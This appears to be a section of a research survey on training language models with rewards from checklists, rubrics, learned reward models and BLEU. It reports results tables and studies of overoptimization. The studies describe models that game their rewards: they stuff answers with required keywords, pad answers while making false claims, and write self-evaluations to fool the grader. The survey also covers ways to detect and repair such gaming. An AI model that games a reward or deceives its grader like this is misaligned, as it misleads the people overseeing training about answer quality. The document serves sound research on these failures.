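SPICE ranked captioning systems well but failed as a reward. Viswanathan and colleagues compared their checklists with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, both as evaluation metrics and as rewards. RewardBench tests how often a scorer picks the better of two answers. FollowBench measures how often a trained model meets every constraint in a prompt, and AlpacaEval compares the trained model's answers to everyday requests with another model's.

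| Scorer | RewardBench, mean of three categories | FollowBench after training | AlpacaEval after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 71.4 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 93.7 | 69.5 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 88.2 | 70.4 | 38.1 |
| Checklists | 80.2 | 75.3 | 37.1 |

The checklists were the least accurate at ranking answers, but training on them produced the model that followed constraints best on FollowBench, while training on either reward model made constraint following worse. FollowBench resembles a checklist, so the checklist reward may have had the same kind of advantage there that a BLEU-4 reward has when the test is BLEU-4. On AlpacaEval, which measures general quality, the rewards that ranked answers more accurately produced better models.

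Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Tail*, offer a theoretical reason why a reward that ranks answers well can still fail as a training target. In their analysis, overoptimization depends mainly on whether the reward distinguishes excellent answers from very good ones. The starting model rarely writes excellent answers, so testing the reward on that model's output gives little evidence of whether it makes this distinction.

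### What the reward leaves out

Pyatkin and colleagues applied their constraint training to an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model. The training included all 25 types of constraint from IFEval, a popular benchmark, but none of the 58 types in their own benchmark, IFBench.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
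| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |

The model became much better at following constraints, including new ones, but its general answers got worse. GPT-4.1 also preferred the original model's answers when it judged them against the prompts without the constraints. One prompt asked what discount would maximize a flower shop's profit and required at least 972 words, several keywords, and the word "interview" five times. The printed answer just repeats the required words in bold, over and over. Like the sentence fragments that scored well on ROUGE, it contains the right words but is useless to a reader.

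Programs cannot easily check content or style. *VerIF* (2025) combined code checks with a language-model grader and scored 72.0 on CFBench, another constraint benchmark, compared with 59.0 using code checks alone.

A good grader does not solve the problem if the rubric itself is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on medical rubrics with GPT-OSS-120B, one of the more accurate graders they tested. Three leading language models then compared the trained model's answers with the original's. When they used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4 percent. These are the changes in their ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7:

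| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent was on accuracy or things to avoid. After training, the model met more of the criteria for content (42.5 percent, up from 27.6) and slightly fewer of the criteria for accuracy or things to avoid (49.6 percent, down from 51.6). Its answers grew longer and made more false claims. One would expect this from a reward for coverage, but Mahmoud and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational. Language models judged the answers, and no people compared them.

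Rubric training does not always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on expert-written criteria for complex instructions. The model's average rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while its answers became a third shorter. The paper also used these prompts to choose the best version of the model, so the score gain may be somewhat inflated.

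### Repairs and their costs

Designers of earlier rewards often had to add a rule after a model found a way around the existing ones, as Jaques and colleagues did when their molecule generator kept writing ammonia. Viswanathan and colleagues also added a rule after finding that early versions of their model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The rule, which was included in every checklist with the maximum weight, required the response to address the request directly, without irrelevant material and in a suitable tone. The final model improved on all five benchmarks they used.

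Pyatkin and colleagues' fix had a larger downside. They added a general reward model, and an answer that passed its constraint check gained 1 point if that model scored it above a threshold and lost 0.5 points otherwise. AlpacaEval 2 recovered to 31.6, but IFBench dropped to 30, erasing about three quarters of the gain on new constraints. Part of the drop may reflect shorter training, since this run lasted 1,100 steps and a typical one about 2,000. The formula also only partly closes the original loophole. If a constraint is worth 1 point, a useless answer that satisfies it still gets 0.5 points, while a good answer that misses it gets none.

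More accurate grading also helps, but only partly. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the stronger grader, the drop in overall quality shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. These smaller drops occurred with rubrics that still included little about what to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues also describe work by Yun He's team, whose models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader. That team proposed extra criteria to counter this.

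Some newer methods routinely repair rubrics. In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model revises the rubric during training and records lessons for later. A sample entry in its instructions describes a criterion for wit as "prone to sarcasm hacks". *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each step so that the model being trained cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list.

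There is good evidence that written rewards need repeated fixes, but weaker evidence that one fix creates the next loophole. In Mahmoud's experiments, the gap in the rubrics existed from the start, and better grading only made it easier to see.

### Checking with a separate measure

The training score can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met since the previous check, 25 steps earlier, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three of their leading models rejected.

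| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, most of the new credit it gave was undeserved. The model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. With the stronger grader, the HealthBench score rose until the end of training. Each setup had only one training run, so the exact turning point could be partly due to chance.

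Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They sampled answers with the rubric in the model's instructions, then compared the probability the model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model absorbs the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three-model panel's score. However, it depends on the same rubric as the reward, so it should not be expected to reveal important omissions in that rubric.

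Gunjal and colleagues report that their best rubric method beat training on a direct 1-to-10 rating by up to 31 percent, in relative terms, on HealthBench. The HealthBench rubrics were independent of the training rubrics, but GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning which flawed answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The gain of up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because that multiple-choice science test has known answers.

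Many leading models scored above 80 percent on IFEval but below 50 percent on IFBench, a new benchmark for following constraints, which suggests that developers had fitted their models to the familiar constraints. But Tülu's gain of 19 points on IFBench shows that constraint training can also teach a skill that carries over to new constraints.

### A grader that can read

The comparison with ROUGE does not hold for the grader. A language model can usually detect that "the mat sat on the cat" reverses the meaning of the reference "the cat sat on the mat", while ROUGE cannot. The model can also accept a paraphrase that shares no words with the reference.

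How well the grader judges a response depends on what it is asked to decide. In an example from Viswanathan and colleagues, the task is to translate a greeting into Spanish, and one response is a jumble of fragments from several languages. The grader gave this response 100 out of 100 when asked for an overall score, but 0 when it worked through the checklist. The program that was supposed to check the response also gave it 100.

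Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 cases in which a training grader had wrongly given credit. The errors fell into three groups of similar size:

- The criterion had several parts, and the answer met only some of them (36 percent).
- The answer never made the required point, but the grader inferred it or overlooked a missing reason or qualification (35 percent).
- The answer mentioned a related idea or the general topic, not the specific claim (29 percent).

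The last group of errors resembles word overlap, since it gives credit for being about the right subject. Across all the groups, GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. These errors consistently favour certain kinds of answer, so a model can learn to produce those answers, whereas random grading errors would average out over many answers, as noise did in the simulated translation ratings.

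Anyone can also work out from the ROUGE formula which additions will raise the score, whereas a language model's biases are hidden in its parameters. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known biases in a grader, which let them see when a model began to exploit each one.

### BLEU as a reward in 2025

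The main counterexample to the old findings comes from Chang and colleagues, who trained language models on BLEU, one of the old metrics, with a method they called BLEUBERI. Their models improved about as much as those trained on a modern reward model.

The first experiment tested BLEU as a judge. Other language models wrote reference answers to 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. Of each pair, the answer with the higher BLEU score against these references counted as BLEU's choice.

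| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU with five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6 percent for the larger reward model, but the section that reports the test gives 77.6 percent. The second figure is the better one to use, and BLEU is 3.4 points lower.

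For training, they collected 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores. Each prompt had one reference, written by a person or a language model. The model trained with GRPO for one pass through the data. The table shows averages over four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
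|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model (8 billion parameters) | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Maximum likelihood, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Maximum likelihood, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

A random reward had greatly improved a Qwen model's mathematics scores in earlier work, but here it added only one point to the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse. Nearly all of the larger model's 10-point gain from BLEU rewards therefore came from the information in the scores.

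The last row shows that, with the same number of training steps, maximum likelihood training on the same references did slightly better than the BLEU reward for the larger Qwen model and clearly better for the smaller one. The BLEU reward was a workable way to learn from good references, but these results don't show that it works better than imitating them. Chang and colleagues caution that equal steps do not make the comparison entirely fair, because the two methods use the data very differently.

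#### Signs of metric gaming

The BLEU-trained model did not obviously pad its answers. The larger Qwen model's answers averaged 686 tokens after BLEU training, 554 after training on the reward model, and 947 after one pass of maximum-likelihood training. About 27 percent of the BLEU-trained model's answers began with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1 percent of the references contained that word, so BLEU rarely rewarded it. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency from pretraining.

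The BLEU-trained model's answers were also at least as factual as those of the model trained on a reward model. On an automatic measure that checks claims against web searches, it scored 89.0 to the other model's 87.0 on one set of questions and 54.2 to 50.5 on another. The two were almost equal on a third set. Although BLEU doesn't check facts, an answer can match a correct figure in the reference, such as a population of 6.1 billion, only by giving the same figure.

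Two annotators compared 120 pairs of answers from these two models without knowing which was which. Counting ties, the first found the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5 percent of pairs, and the second in 52.5 percent. The second therefore preferred the answer from the model trained with the reward model in the other 47.5 percent. Both annotators had co-written the paper but had not helped set up the comparison. Their agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.34 on the 63 pairs where both had a preference. The study rules out a collapse like that of the ROUGE-trained summaries, but it is too small to establish that the two models are equally good.

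Other research favours learned rewards. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* trained some models on PrefBERT, a small learned scorer, and others on traditional metrics. In its human evaluation, answers from the PrefBERT-trained models matched people's preferences better.

### Why BLEU worked this time

Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. They varied the references but did not isolate the effects of the other two.

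Pretrained models already write fluent text, so most of the answers that GRPO compares are readable, and BLEU only has to score the more useful ones higher. The Llama model was weaker at following instructions, so it first needed maximum-likelihood training on the full 50,000 examples.

With 1,000 training prompts, training on the original references produced an average score of 45.3, and training on references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 42.4. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 34.6, hardly more than the starting model's 34.3. BLEU with Gemini references had agreed with users 69.5 percent of the time, so this is another case in which a metric that judged answers fairly well worked poorly as a reward. The length of Gemini's references may explain the result. They averaged 670 tokens, but the model could write at most 512 during training, so BLEU's brevity penalty would have applied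 to many of its answers regardless of their quality.

Rubrics also work better when they are written with access to a reference answer. When Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench prompts, such rubrics led to a score of 35.9 percent, compared with 32.0 percent for rubrics written without a reference answer and 34.8 percent for rubrics written by people.

**Long answers.** A single sentence often gets a BLEU-4 score of zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference. A 300-word answer has 297 such runs, so even a mediocre one is likely to match somewhere. A good long answer is also likely to share headings, names and numbers with the reference. Once an answer is as long as the reference, BLEU discourages padding more than a ROUGE F-score or a list of things to include does, much as GLEU did in translation.

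The main runs lasted only 1,250 steps, with a low learning rate. The run on the 1,000 hardest prompts scored 45.3 and the run on 5,000 scored 44.6, so most of the benefit seems to come early. Chang and colleagues did not study longer training, and it is unknown whether a model would eventually learn to exploit BLEU.

The results may not carry over to every task. The training prompts were in English and mostly about writing. BLEU scores matched users' judgments poorly on mathematics, where two correct solutions can look very different.
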